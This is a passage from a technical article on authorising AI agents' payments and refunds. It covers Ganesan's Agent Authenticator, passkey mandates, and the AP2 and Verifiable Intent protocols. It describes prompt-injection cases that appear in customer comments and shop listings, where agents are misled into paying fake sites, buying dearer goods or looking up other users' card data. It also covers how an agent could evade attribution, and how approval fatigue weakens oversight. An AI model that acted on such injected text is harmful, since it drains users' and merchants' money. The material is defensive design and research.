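Disclosing the exact coordinates of a server in a known data centre matters little, but those of a laptop or phone can reveal where a person lives. For laptops and phones, V-PEA offers a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a pair of coordinates lies inside the approved zone without revealing the coordinates.

Suppose the manager's laptop has to show that it is in Frankfurt before the manager can approve refunds. Software on the laptop uses a proof system called Plonky2 to generate a proof from the coordinates and the zone, then stores the proof online. The bundle contains the proof's web address instead of the coordinates, and the location hash is the hash of the proof. The verifier downloads the proof, compares its hash with the one the TPM signed, and checks the proof.

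The verifier learns that the coordinates are in the zone, but not where in it. This reveals little about the position if the zone is the whole Frankfurt area, but almost everything if it is a single building. Proofs for several overlapping zones can also narrow down the position.

The proof lets a verifier recognize the same laptop each time, because every bundle contains the TPM's public key. The bundle includes the sensor's serial number only as part of a hash, but someone who can guess the number can confirm it by computing the hash.

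The proof also adds no evidence that the location is true. Anyone can find coordinates inside Frankfurt on a map and prove that those coordinates are in the zone. The proof is meaningful only if approved software took the coordinates from a genuine sensor, so Krishnan and colleagues rely on the TPM's signature here too. They also require an independent audit of the program that defines the zone, because a mistake such as a misplaced boundary would produce valid proofs of the wrong statement.

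The draft requires verifiers to reject proofs that are too old, but the location data has no field for when the proof was made. Unless the proof itself includes the time, malicious software could put an old proof in a new bundle, and the TPM would sign it with a current nonce.

Zero-knowledge proofs also fit poorly with the mobile operator's signature. The draft's example combines the two, but the location data the operator signs would then contain only the proof's web address and format, not a location. A verifier that wants the operator to confirm that the device is in the zone would need a separate statement from the operator.

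## The Agent Authenticator: approval signed with a person's passkey

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, adds a signature from the shop manager to show what the manager agreed to. The manager signs the agent's limits with an ordinary passkey, and signs again when the agent attempts something risky. A key, an expiry time and a location can't show this agreement because they all concern the machine that runs the agent.

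Ganesan has not built the Agent Authenticator. The paper contains no measurements and only an informal security analysis, with formal proofs left to future work. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a closely related system, in which a passkey on the user's phone signs a digest of the exact action. They formally proved some of its properties but did not test it on people.

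### Four keys and four assurance levels

Ganesan treats the agent, meaning the model's process and everything it starts, as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and owns its network connections. The Agent Authenticator is a separate background program with its own privileges. It holds keys in secure hardware, enforces the manager's limits and signs requests. The model has no access to any of the four keys.

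| Key | Where it is | Purpose | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The manager's passkey | Signs the agent's limits and later approvals | Long |
| Identity key | Secure hardware in the agent's machine | Identifies this Agent Authenticator | As long as the machine or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, one key for each agent and service | Signs requests to that service | One task in the cloud; on a local machine, until the limits expire or someone revokes it |
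| Evidence key | The same hardware | Signs the log of actions | Replaced at intervals, so that a stolen key cannot forge older entries |

A payment service can't be expected to understand every manufacturer's attestation format. A verifier therefore reduces the evidence to one of four assurance levels:

- **AL3:** The keys are in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware has measured the runtime.
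- **AL2:** The keys are in dedicated hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, but the other software on the machine is not isolated.
- **AL1:** The keys are in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the only evidence is a cloud platform's identity for the program.
- **AL0:** The keys are in ordinary software.

The payment service can then set a simple rule, such as requiring AL2 for refunds. Google's Agent Identity would probably count as AL1. The level describes how well the machine protects the key, so a server with a TPM stays at AL2 even after someone installs a poisoned package on it.

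### Registration and the mandate

Before the agent can use the payment service, the manager has to sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, within what limits and until when:

1. The runtime asks the payment service to register the agent, and the service returns a nonce.
2. The Agent Authenticator creates a key pair for this agent and this service, with an attestation that covers the nonce.
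3. It shows the manager a draft mandate in plain language, on the same machine or on the manager's phone.
4. The manager signs the mandate with a passkey.
5. The payment service checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate. It stores the agent's public key under the manager's account as a separate credential, which an administrator can revoke without locking out the manager.

Step 4 works with existing phones and USB keys, because the hash of the mandate simply takes the place of the website's random challenge.

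Ganesan lists what a mandate contains but gives no refund example. For the shop it might look like this, with invented field names:

```
{
  "agent_key": "q7RkV2...",
  "authenticator": "frankfurt-server-1",
  "minimum_assurance": "AL2",
  "relying_parties": ["pay.example.com"],
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "batch": "2026-12-01-A",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max_amount": 500
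  }],
  "needs_fresh_approval": [
    "refund above 100 EUR",
    "refund to an account other than the one that paid"
  ],
  "subdelegation": false,
  "exp": 1796131800
}
```

The mandate expires at 14:30, but Ganesan's list has no start time, so the agent could begin as soon as registration is complete, even before 14:00. The €500 limit applies to each refund separately. To limit the total, the mandate would need another field, and the payment service would have to keep a running sum.

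### A routine refund and a step-up approval

At 14:05 the agent decides to refund €40 for order 1182. The runtime connects to the payment service and receives a challenge. The Agent Authenticator checks that the mandate has not expired and covers this service and action. It also checks that the machine still meets the required assurance level. It then fills in a record called AgentData and signs it with the agent credential key.

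AgentData contains the service's identifier and web address, its challenge, the agent's credential identifier, the hash of the mandate, the assurance level, a counter and the action. It also has one flag that shows whether the action is within the mandate and another that shows whether a person has approved this particular action. For the €40 action, the second flag is off and the manager gets no approval request on their phone.

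At 14:12 the agent attempts a refund of €250, which requires a step-up approval, a fresh human approval for one risky action. The Agent Authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone. The manager reads it and unlocks the passkey, which signs this challenge:

challenge = SHA-256(AgentData)

The Agent Authenticator attaches the manager's signature to its own. If the action field includes the amount and the payee, nobody can reuse the approval for €2,500 or for another customer. The payment service's challenge works only once, so nobody can reuse the approval for a second €250 either.

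The payment service has to keep its challenge valid while the manager finds the phone. If the challenge lasts one minute and the manager takes five minutes, the agent has to start again and the manager gets a second prompt for the same refund.

### Why the runtime names the destination

The model can request an action, but the runtime fills in the web address from the open TLS connection. Browsers do the same for passkeys.

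Suppose a customer's comment leads the agent to "confirm" a refund at pay-example.net, a fake website that forwards challenges from the real payment service. If the model could choose the address, it might request a signature for pay.example.com and send it to the fake website. Because the runtime supplies the address instead, the Agent Authenticator looks for a key for pay-example.net, finds none and refuses to sign.

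This protection depends on the runtime. At AL2, malware with the agent's privileges might be able to alter the runtime and supply a false address. This is harder at AL3 because the verifier can check the runtime's measurement.

### The payment service's nine checks

Ganesan has the payment service make its checks in this order:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| 1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | Someone uses an agent that the shop has shut down |
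| 2. The service identifier and address match its own | A fake website passes on a signature made for itself |
| 3. The challenge is fresh and unused | Someone resends an old request |
| 4. The signature is valid | A thief has no key, or someone changes the amount in transit |
| 5. The counter has increased | Someone has cloned the key |
| 6. The mandate's hash matches the registered mandate, which has not expired | Someone substitutes a broader mandate or acts after 14:30 |
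| 7. The mandate permits the action | A misled agent tries to change the payout settings |
| 8. The assurance level satisfies the mandate and the service's own policy | Someone uses a machine that protects its keys too weakly |
| 9. Where the mandate requires it, a valid human approval covers this AgentData | Malware or a misled agent tries a risky refund alone |

A misled agent passes the first six checks, so the precision of the mandate matters most. If the mandate allowed any refund up to €100 to any account, an instruction hidden in a customer's comment could cause the agent to send out €99 at a time without an approval request going to the manager's phone.

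The counter could cause false alarms, because Ganesan has the service revoke any credential whose counter fails to increase. If the agent sends two refund requests at once and the second arrives first, the delayed request has a lower counter than the one already received. The service could then revoke a legitimate agent's credential in the middle of a batch. A service that allows parallel requests would need to accept counters that arrive slightly out of order.

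After the checks, the payment service issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. The runtime submits the refund with this token. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the amount or the payee, so the token has to carry the approved details, and the payment service has to compare them with the refund it receives and accept the token only once. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for €250 to one customer and send €2,500 to another.

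### A signed record of each action

Every request that uses a credential passes through the Agent Authenticator, which writes a record each time it signs or refuses. The record shows the agent, the mandate and the person behind it, the action, the target and the outcome. Each record is signed with the evidence key and includes a hash of the previous one, so removing a record breaks the chain.

Each request also includes the latest hash. If the shop later deleted a refund from its log, the payment service would still have a hash that the altered log could not reproduce. The Agent Authenticator registers hashes with an outside transparency service from time to time. It also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so if an administrator switches it off, others can detect the gap.

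Actions that don't use a credential, such as editing a file, don't pass through the Agent Authenticator. The runtime can report them, and the log labels those reports as less reliable.

In Ganesan's qualitative judgment, the design would have blocked three of five past incidents, including the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, and contained the other two. This assumes that the services involved had adopted it. An attacker could still have stolen an old npm token that a developer kept in a file for a tool that didn't support the design.

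### Whose approval is it?

A valid approval shows that someone unlocked a device holding the registered passkey. Whether that person was the manager depends on enrolment. An intruder who once got into the manager's account and added another passkey can sign mandates in the manager's name, and all nine checks will pass. A shop that wants a named person on record has to verify who is enrolling, and be just as careful when someone reports a lost phone and asks to register a new one.

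A colleague who knows the phone's PIN can also approve. *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes a protocol proposed by iProov, a biometrics company, in which an outside provider vouches that a person was present and approved a specific action. This would be more direct evidence of a person than an unlocked passkey, but the shop would have to trust the provider.

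Someone who took over the account that syncs the manager's passkeys might also be able to approve refunds, even from a device the manager has never seen. Ganesan recommends passkeys that stay on one device but doesn't require them.

The payment service can enforce this itself by checking the backup flag and rejecting approvals from passkeys that sync. The shop would then probably have to buy USB keys for its managers, since phones usually sync passkeys by default.

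### What the manager sees

Because a passkey signs only a hash, other software has to show the manager a summary of the refund. If the agent wrote that summary, a misled agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine refund. In Ganesan's design, the Agent Authenticator prepares the summary instead.

A passkey works only for the website that registered it, so the approval request has to appear on a page or in an app that belongs to the payment service, or to the shop's login provider if the passkey is registered there. Ganesan doesn't specify which of them controls the screen.

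The payment service seems the better choice to draw the screen. It can already move the shop's money without an approval, so drawing the screen gives it little extra power over the funds. But a dishonest payment service could get the manager's signature on something the manager never saw, and produce that signature in a later dispute.

The first version of the web standard partly addressed this with an optional extension, txAuthSimple, which let the passkey device display text for the user to approve. No browser implemented it, and W3C removed it from the next version. In *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, a discussion on W3C's mailing list, a contributor whose team had built a passkey device with a screen believed that browser makers did not want to display text supplied by websites.

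Payments are an exception, because W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* lets a passkey sign the merchant's address, the amount and the currency. But Lindemann (2024) pointed out in *Revised txAuthSimple extension* that "there is no way to show and approve non-payment transactions", which would include a mandate. Commercial products have the same limitation. Thales, which sells a transaction-signing extension for passkeys, tells developers that their application should display the details before it requests the signature.

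### Do people read what they approve?

Even an accurate screen helps only if the manager reads it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file called report.csv. The recipient was correct and the file name looked harmless, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

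Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

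Volunteers clearly approved fewer bad requests when they had more information. The advantage of the last screen over the log is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Every second request the volunteers saw was bad, so they were probably more alert than a manager who sees one bad request a year.

For a suspicious refund, the equivalent of the last screen would show the manager's original limits, the exact payee, and a sentence such as "This account is not the one that paid for the order." The manager also needs enough time, since 40 refunds at 33 seconds each would take 22 minutes of the half hour. The service should limit repeated requests because an attacker needs only one approval. If a manager approves 24.2% of bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts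 succeeds is 1 − 0.758³, or 56%.

Setting limits in advance did not solve this problem in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected each action separately. The other first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, much like a mandate with step-up approvals. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach.

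People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a person. When the agent asked, people approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. But every "never" rule held, and these rules blocked 31 actions. A mandate that forbids refunds to new accounts would protect the shop better than one that requires the agent to ask the manager about them.

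People pay less attention to approval prompts as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in the test environment than in their own projects.

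Many people eventually stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Ganesan's design would make it harder to switch approvals off, because the payment service enforces them. But a tired manager could still avoid repeated approvals by signing a very broad mandate.

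Software might also broaden the mandate on the manager's behalf after enough approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Ganesan acknowledges the risk of fatigue and calls for user studies. Until someone tests this design on people, we won't know how many bad refunds a passkey prompt would stop.

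### Which program asked for the signature?

If the shop's agent runs on the manager's laptop instead of a server, the Agent Authenticator has another problem. The laptop's security chip can't identify which program is requesting a signature, and the agent, the browser and any malware often run under the same user account.

In Ganesan's design, the Agent Authenticator signs only for processes it launched. It follows the chain of parent processes and, where the operating system allows, checks the program's code signature, which identifies the publisher. Both are software checks, and an administrator can defeat them.

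Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, proposes a similar arrangement for the password manager 1Password. An app that the user already trusts checks the agent's code signature at each request and issues a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. The authorization server gives narrower permissions to a personal laptop than to a company-managed one. Culea concedes that a code signature is weaker than hardware proof, and that other programs running under the same account can read a token from memory while it is valid. A code signature also identifies the program file, not the instructions it is following, so a properly signed Python interpreter may be running either an agent or malware.

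Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how far current tools go. In an experiment published on 1 December, Steele wanted the activity log of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to distinguish an engineer's requests from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop:

1. Coding agents set recognizable environment variables when they start other programs. Claude Code, for example, sets one with its session number. Steele's program looks for these variables when something requests AWS credentials.
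2. The program proves its own identity to a server with a key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, which no other program can use. App Attest, a service that Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27, can also let a server verify that a request came from an unaltered copy of an app.
3. The server issues a token that names the engineer and the agent, and AWS copies both into its log.

The resulting log entry listed the engineer, the laptop's serial number, a coding agent called Amp and the agent's session. It recorded the evidence for the agent's involvement as "env", meaning an environment variable.

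That evidence is easy to remove. Steele notes that a malicious agent could start the program with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process, and describes the detection as best-effort, meant to improve records rather than enforce restrictions. The hardware reliably shows which program answered the server, but not who asked that program to answer. An AI wrote all the code, and Steele did not review it closely.

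The error is also dangerous, because a request without the variables looks human. If AWS gave engineers more freedom than their agents, malware could gain that freedom by deleting the variables. Steele suggests requiring Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, for sensitive access. A fingerprint is much stronger evidence that a person is present than a missing variable is.

App Attest may not fit the Agent Authenticator neatly either. An Apple engineer explains in *AppAttest for MacOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that on a Mac only an app's main program can use App Attest, and that the key is tied to that app's identity. Ganesan describes the local Agent Authenticator as a background program, so a Mac version might need to be a full app.

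### The delegation model of South and colleagues

Ganesan builds on an earlier proposal for signed delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth 2.0, and uses three tokens. The login provider issues the manager's ordinary ID token. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The manager then signs a delegation token that refers to both, for example by their hashes, and can state what the agent may do and until when.

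A payment service that trusts the login provider can check all three tokens, and many companies already have a suitable provider. But South and colleagues leave the agent's keys with its owner and don't require hardware to protect them. Ganesan adds the hardware key, the attestation and a signature for each risky action.

South and colleagues give more attention to how a person would write the limits. They recommend limiting the resources the agent can reach before limiting its tasks. Ordinary software can enforce "no access to the payroll folder" exactly, while "process today's refunds" is open to interpretation. A language model could translate the manager's plain sentence into formal rules for the manager to review.

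A mandate has the same weak point in reverse. The manager reads a plain-language version but signs the formal one, which the payment service enforces. If the translation leaves out a field, the manager has signed a field they never read. South and colleagues also warned in 2025 that frequent approval requests would lead to "prompt fatigue".

Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes authority to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person consents at the time and authority is handed over only once, and that the lack of a standard format for longer chains is holding back adoption by companies. Ganesan proposes child mandates. If the manager's mandate permitted it, the refund agent could give a helper authority over refunds below €20 until 14:20. The helper's mandate could not cover more services or actions than the refund agent's, expire later or have a lower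 assurance level, and the helper's own key would need attestation. The payment service would have to check every mandate in the chain, back to the manager's signature.

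## Agent payments: AP2 and Verifiable Intent

The Agent Authenticator is still a design, but payment companies have drafted similar mandates for purchases. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In March 2026 Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced on 28 April that it would use both as a starting point for its own standards.

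Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants "a racket and some balls under $300" from one shop. Suppose the shop sells a club racket for $159, a pro racket for $259 and balls at $6 a can.

### AP2's two mandates

AP2 splits the user's approval into two mandates so that each company sees only what it needs. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment. It goes to the credential provider that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, and sometimes also to the card network.

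According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's limits, such as a maximum price. A closed mandate authorizes one exact transaction. Before the agent can prepare one, the shop has to sign the final cart. Both closed mandates then contain the same hash:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(the shop's signed cart)

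A thief therefore cannot use the payment approval for another cart.

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker, so all checks must run in ordinary code. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not involve a language model, although it can be part of the same app as the agent.

Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign the user's approval. The user signs with their own key, which an outside issuer vouches for. The company signs with its own key after the user has agreed on the company's screen. Having the company sign is simpler, but the shop and the credential provider have to trust it, because its signature looks the same whether or not the user agreed.

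### A purchase with the user present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps. For the racket they would go like this:

1. The agent puts the club racket and three cans of balls in a cart, for $177 in all. The shop signs the cart.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards that the credential provider offers and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the goods, the price, the shop and the card. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
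4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks the user's signature and compares the hash in the mandate with the hash of the cart it signed.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

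The mandates don't need the $300 limit, because the user sees the exact price. As with the Agent Authenticator, the approval depends on what the screen shows and whether the user reads it.

### A purchase with the user absent

Version 0.2 of AP2, from April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes alone. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs two open mandates and leaves. For the racket, their main contents might be:

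```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Tennis shop" }] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [
        { "id": "racket", "quantity": 1,
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "RKT-100", "title": "Club racket" },
            { "id": "RKT-200", "title": "Pro racket" }] },
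        { "id": "balls", "quantity": 3,
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "BAL-3", "title": "Can of balls" }] }] }],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "exp": 1796133600
}

{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 29999 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Tennis shop" }] },
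    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the mandate above" }],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "exp": 1796133600
}
```

The "cnf" field ties both mandates to the agent's key, as in a bound token. If the user signs at 14:00, the mandates expire at 15:00. AP2's example mandates also last an hour, and the specification recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task.

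AP2's standard limits cannot express "a racket" or "some balls", so the agent has to turn the request into product numbers and exact quantities. Here, the user accepts either racket and wants three cans of balls.

Once the agent has a signed cart, its software signs the two closed mandates with the agent's key and sends them with the open ones. Under AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, if the agent's provider signs for the user, the provider's signature is checked in place of the user's.

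| Who checks | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The user's signature on the closed checkout mandate; the cart's hash | The user's signature on the open checkout mandate and the agent's on the closed one; the cart's hash; the allowed shops and items |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The user's signature on the closed payment mandate | The user's signature on the open payment mandate and the agent's on the closed one; the amount, payee and other payment limits |
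| Shop's payment processor | That the payment token belongs to this cart | The same, and the link to the open checkout mandate |

A company that receives a limit it doesn't understand must treat the check as failed. It can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

Only the shop checks the item limits, because the payment mandate contains a hash of the cart and not its contents. A dishonest shop could skip that check and sell the agent a $290 racket that isn't on the list. The credential provider would approve the payment because the payee is allowed and the amount is below $300. The companies on the payment side can enforce the price limit but not the item limits, unless they arrange to see the checkout mandate.

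The $300 limit also applies to each purchase separately. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless a company rejected the previous attempt, but it relies mainly on the agent's own software to enforce this. Credential providers, card networks and processors may refuse a second purchase, but the specification doesn't require them to. Malware that can use the agent's key might therefore buy several rackets before the mandate expires.

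AP2 defines ten kinds of limit. Two cover the shop and the items, and the other eight cover the payee, payment method, payment initiation company, amount, total budget, frequency, date and link to the checkout mandate. None covers the delivery address, so someone who stole the agent's key could have a permitted racket delivered to their own home, unless the shop noticed the unfamiliar address or the parties had added a limit of their own.

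Even the amount can be misread. The documentation defines the maximum for one purchase in whole cents, but an example beside the definition gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A credential provider that read 29999 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user intended.

### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's draft uses the same open and closed approvals and also specifies how the user's key gets its authority. Each signed layer names the key that must sign the next.

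| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, such as a bank | The user's public key, email address and last four card digits | About a year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final cart and payment | About 5 minutes |

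If the user is there to approve the $177 cart, the chain ends at layer 2. The mandates contain no agent key, and the agent only forwards them. If the user is away, layer 2 contains the limits and layer 3 contains the actual purchase. One part of layer 3 contains the payment details for the card network, and the other contains the cart for the shop. As in AP2, both parts contain the same hash of the cart. To check its part, the network verifies the provider's signature on layer 1, uses the user's key in layer 1 to check layer 2, then uses the agent's key in layer 2 to check layer 3. The shop checks its part the same way.

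The permitted limits are close to AP2's. An individual IETF draft lists allowed shops, items and payees, an amount range, a total budget, repeat purchases and a link to the checkout mandate. Mastercard distinguishes limits that software enforces at purchase, such as the amount and the shop, from purely informational descriptions, such as brand, color and size. So the network can refuse a $310 purchase, but the shop might still send a racket in the wrong size.

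Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But the two overlap a good deal, since AP2's mandates are themselves signed evidence of consent.

The lifetimes differ more. AP2's example mandates last an hour, while the limits an absent user sets in Verifiable Intent last at least a day. An agent waiting for a price to drop needs the longer period, but this could also give a thief more time to use a stolen agent key. Under a 30-day mandate, a stolen key would work for 15 days on average, provided the agent hasn't bought the racket yet. Mastercard leaves key management out of the scope of Verifiable Intent, so a shop cannot assume that hardware protects the agent's key.

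### A bad purchase that stays within the limits

Suppose the shop falsely states in its listing that the club racket is out of stock. The agent accepts this and buys the pro racket for $277 in total. The pro racket is on the list, the total is below $300 and every signature is valid, so every company approves the purchase. The user pays $100 more than necessary. A user who was present would see the pro racket and its price on the screen, but might not find out that the cheaper one was available.

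*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested attacks like this on AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present. With one of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite models, a single false claim about stock or how two products were related made the agent switch to the more expensive product in 73.3% of tests. The attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but on one of the two models from other companies it succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Training can therefore probably prevent much of this, but a buyer has no practical way to check whether an agent has had that training.

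Louck and colleagues also tried hidden instructions. In 56% of tests the agent assembled a valid cart that didn't match what the user had been shown. In 90% it looked up another user's payment methods, such as the type and last four digits of a card. No mandate covers that lookup, because it happens before a cart exists.

The sample agent set no limits, and AP2's software accepts an empty list of limits. The results therefore show what a developer risks by copying the sample. A mandate with tight limits would probably have stopped some of the altered carts, and real buyers might have rejected others.

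Louck and colleagues' defence compares the cart with the shop's listing and ties each payment lookup to the user who started the session. In their tests, these checks blocked both kinds of hidden instruction without false alarms. They can't detect a false claim about stock, because the cart still matches the listing. For that attack, the defence asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorize.

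A narrower mandate also helps. If the mandate lists only the club racket, the false claim leaves the user with no racket instead of an expensive one. But the agent drafts the list, and a shop's text might mislead the agent into adding the pro racket before the user signs.

In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the broadest security analysis so far, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 across five ways of deploying it. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one deployment and demonstrated all eight on a system they built. They concluded that AP2 protects the transaction once someone has signed it, but not the product listings, tool results and messages between agents that influence it beforehand. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion about AP2's first version.

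AP2's documentation says that an agent may choose badly, but that the limits keep the worst-case losses "strictly bounded". This is true for a single purchase if the user sets sensible limits and every company enforces the limits it is responsible for.

### Dynamic linking, and what an absent user gives up

European payment law has a related rule called dynamic linking. Online payments often require authentication, and the rule ties the payer's authentication code to a particular amount and payee. If someone changes $177 to $277 after the payer approves, the code is no longer valid. AP2's glossary describes the rule's purpose as ensuring that the payer explicitly consents to these details.

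A closed payment mandate that the user signs has the same property. It names the amount and the payee, and its hash also covers the goods, which dynamic linking does not require. Neither would prevent the deception about stock, because the user would be approving the real price of the wrong racket.

When the user is absent, the user's signature covers a maximum of $299.99 and a named shop. Only the agent signs the exact amount of $177. A user could tie their own signature to an exact amount by setting the minimum and maximum to the same figure, but then the agent couldn't accept a lower price. Neither specification settles whether a signed range satisfies the European rule. Mastercard states that its references to European payment law are informational and that it does not claim compliance.

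The user also gives up the chance to notice a mistake before paying. AP2 partly makes up for this by letting the shop or the credential provider bring the user back into the process. But the shop has little reason to do so when a bad purchase earns it more money, and the credential provider can't see which racket the agent chose.

Letting the agent decide is still reasonable for some purchases. A user who wants concert tickets that sell out in a minute may prefer a slightly wrong seat to none. But a user buying a racket that will still be on sale tomorrow loses little by giving a quick approval first.

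### Who bears the loss

In a dispute, the parties can bring the mandates and receipts together. AP2 prescribes how to check them, including recalculating the cart's hash and matching each receipt to its mandate. The signed record settles some disputes better than others:

| What went wrong | What the signed record shows |
|---|---|
| The agent spent $350 | The amount was over the limit, and the credential provider should have refused |
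| The shop sold a racket that wasn't on the list | The item broke the limits, and the shop should have refused |
| The shop lied about stock, and the agent bought the pro racket | A valid purchase |
| Malware used the agent's key to buy a permitted racket | A valid purchase |
| The agent's provider signed without asking the user | A valid approval |

In the first two cases, the record identifies a company that failed to do its job. In the other three, the user needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a saved copy of the shop's listing or the agent's logs. A valid mandate could even count against the user, because the shop can produce a signature accepting any purchase up to $299.99.

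Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent decides who is liable for a disputed purchase. AP2 is meant to supply evidence that card networks can use to set their own liability rules, and Mastercard leaves dispute resolution out of scope for Verifiable Intent. Louck and colleagues describe Verifiable Intent as proof for use after a transaction, but the network can also use it to refuse a payment that breaks an enforceable limit. If a bad purchase is within the limits, the record is useful only afterwards, and even then it may not help the user.

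### Standards work and live use

FIDO divided the work between two groups. The Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how people delegate actions to agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

The work was still under way in September 2026. That month, McConvey reported in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026) that FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo were all working on frameworks. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote the same month in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

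EMVCo, the body that manages technical standards for payment cards, has published its own draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized. If that information is detailed enough, a bank might be able to see that the agent had bought the wrong racket.

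The user's key also needs a trustworthy issuer. The EU's planned digital identity wallets are one candidate. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European pilot project for these wallets, see them as a foundation for trust in agents' purchases.

There is less evidence of AP2 in live use. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own system because they had no complete public deployment to test, and AP2's sample agents use simulated payment companies. Shops can prepare for AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online catalogs and checkouts. Its August 2026 version has an AP2 extension, which requires the shop to sign its checkout terms and the agent's platform to supply both mandates.

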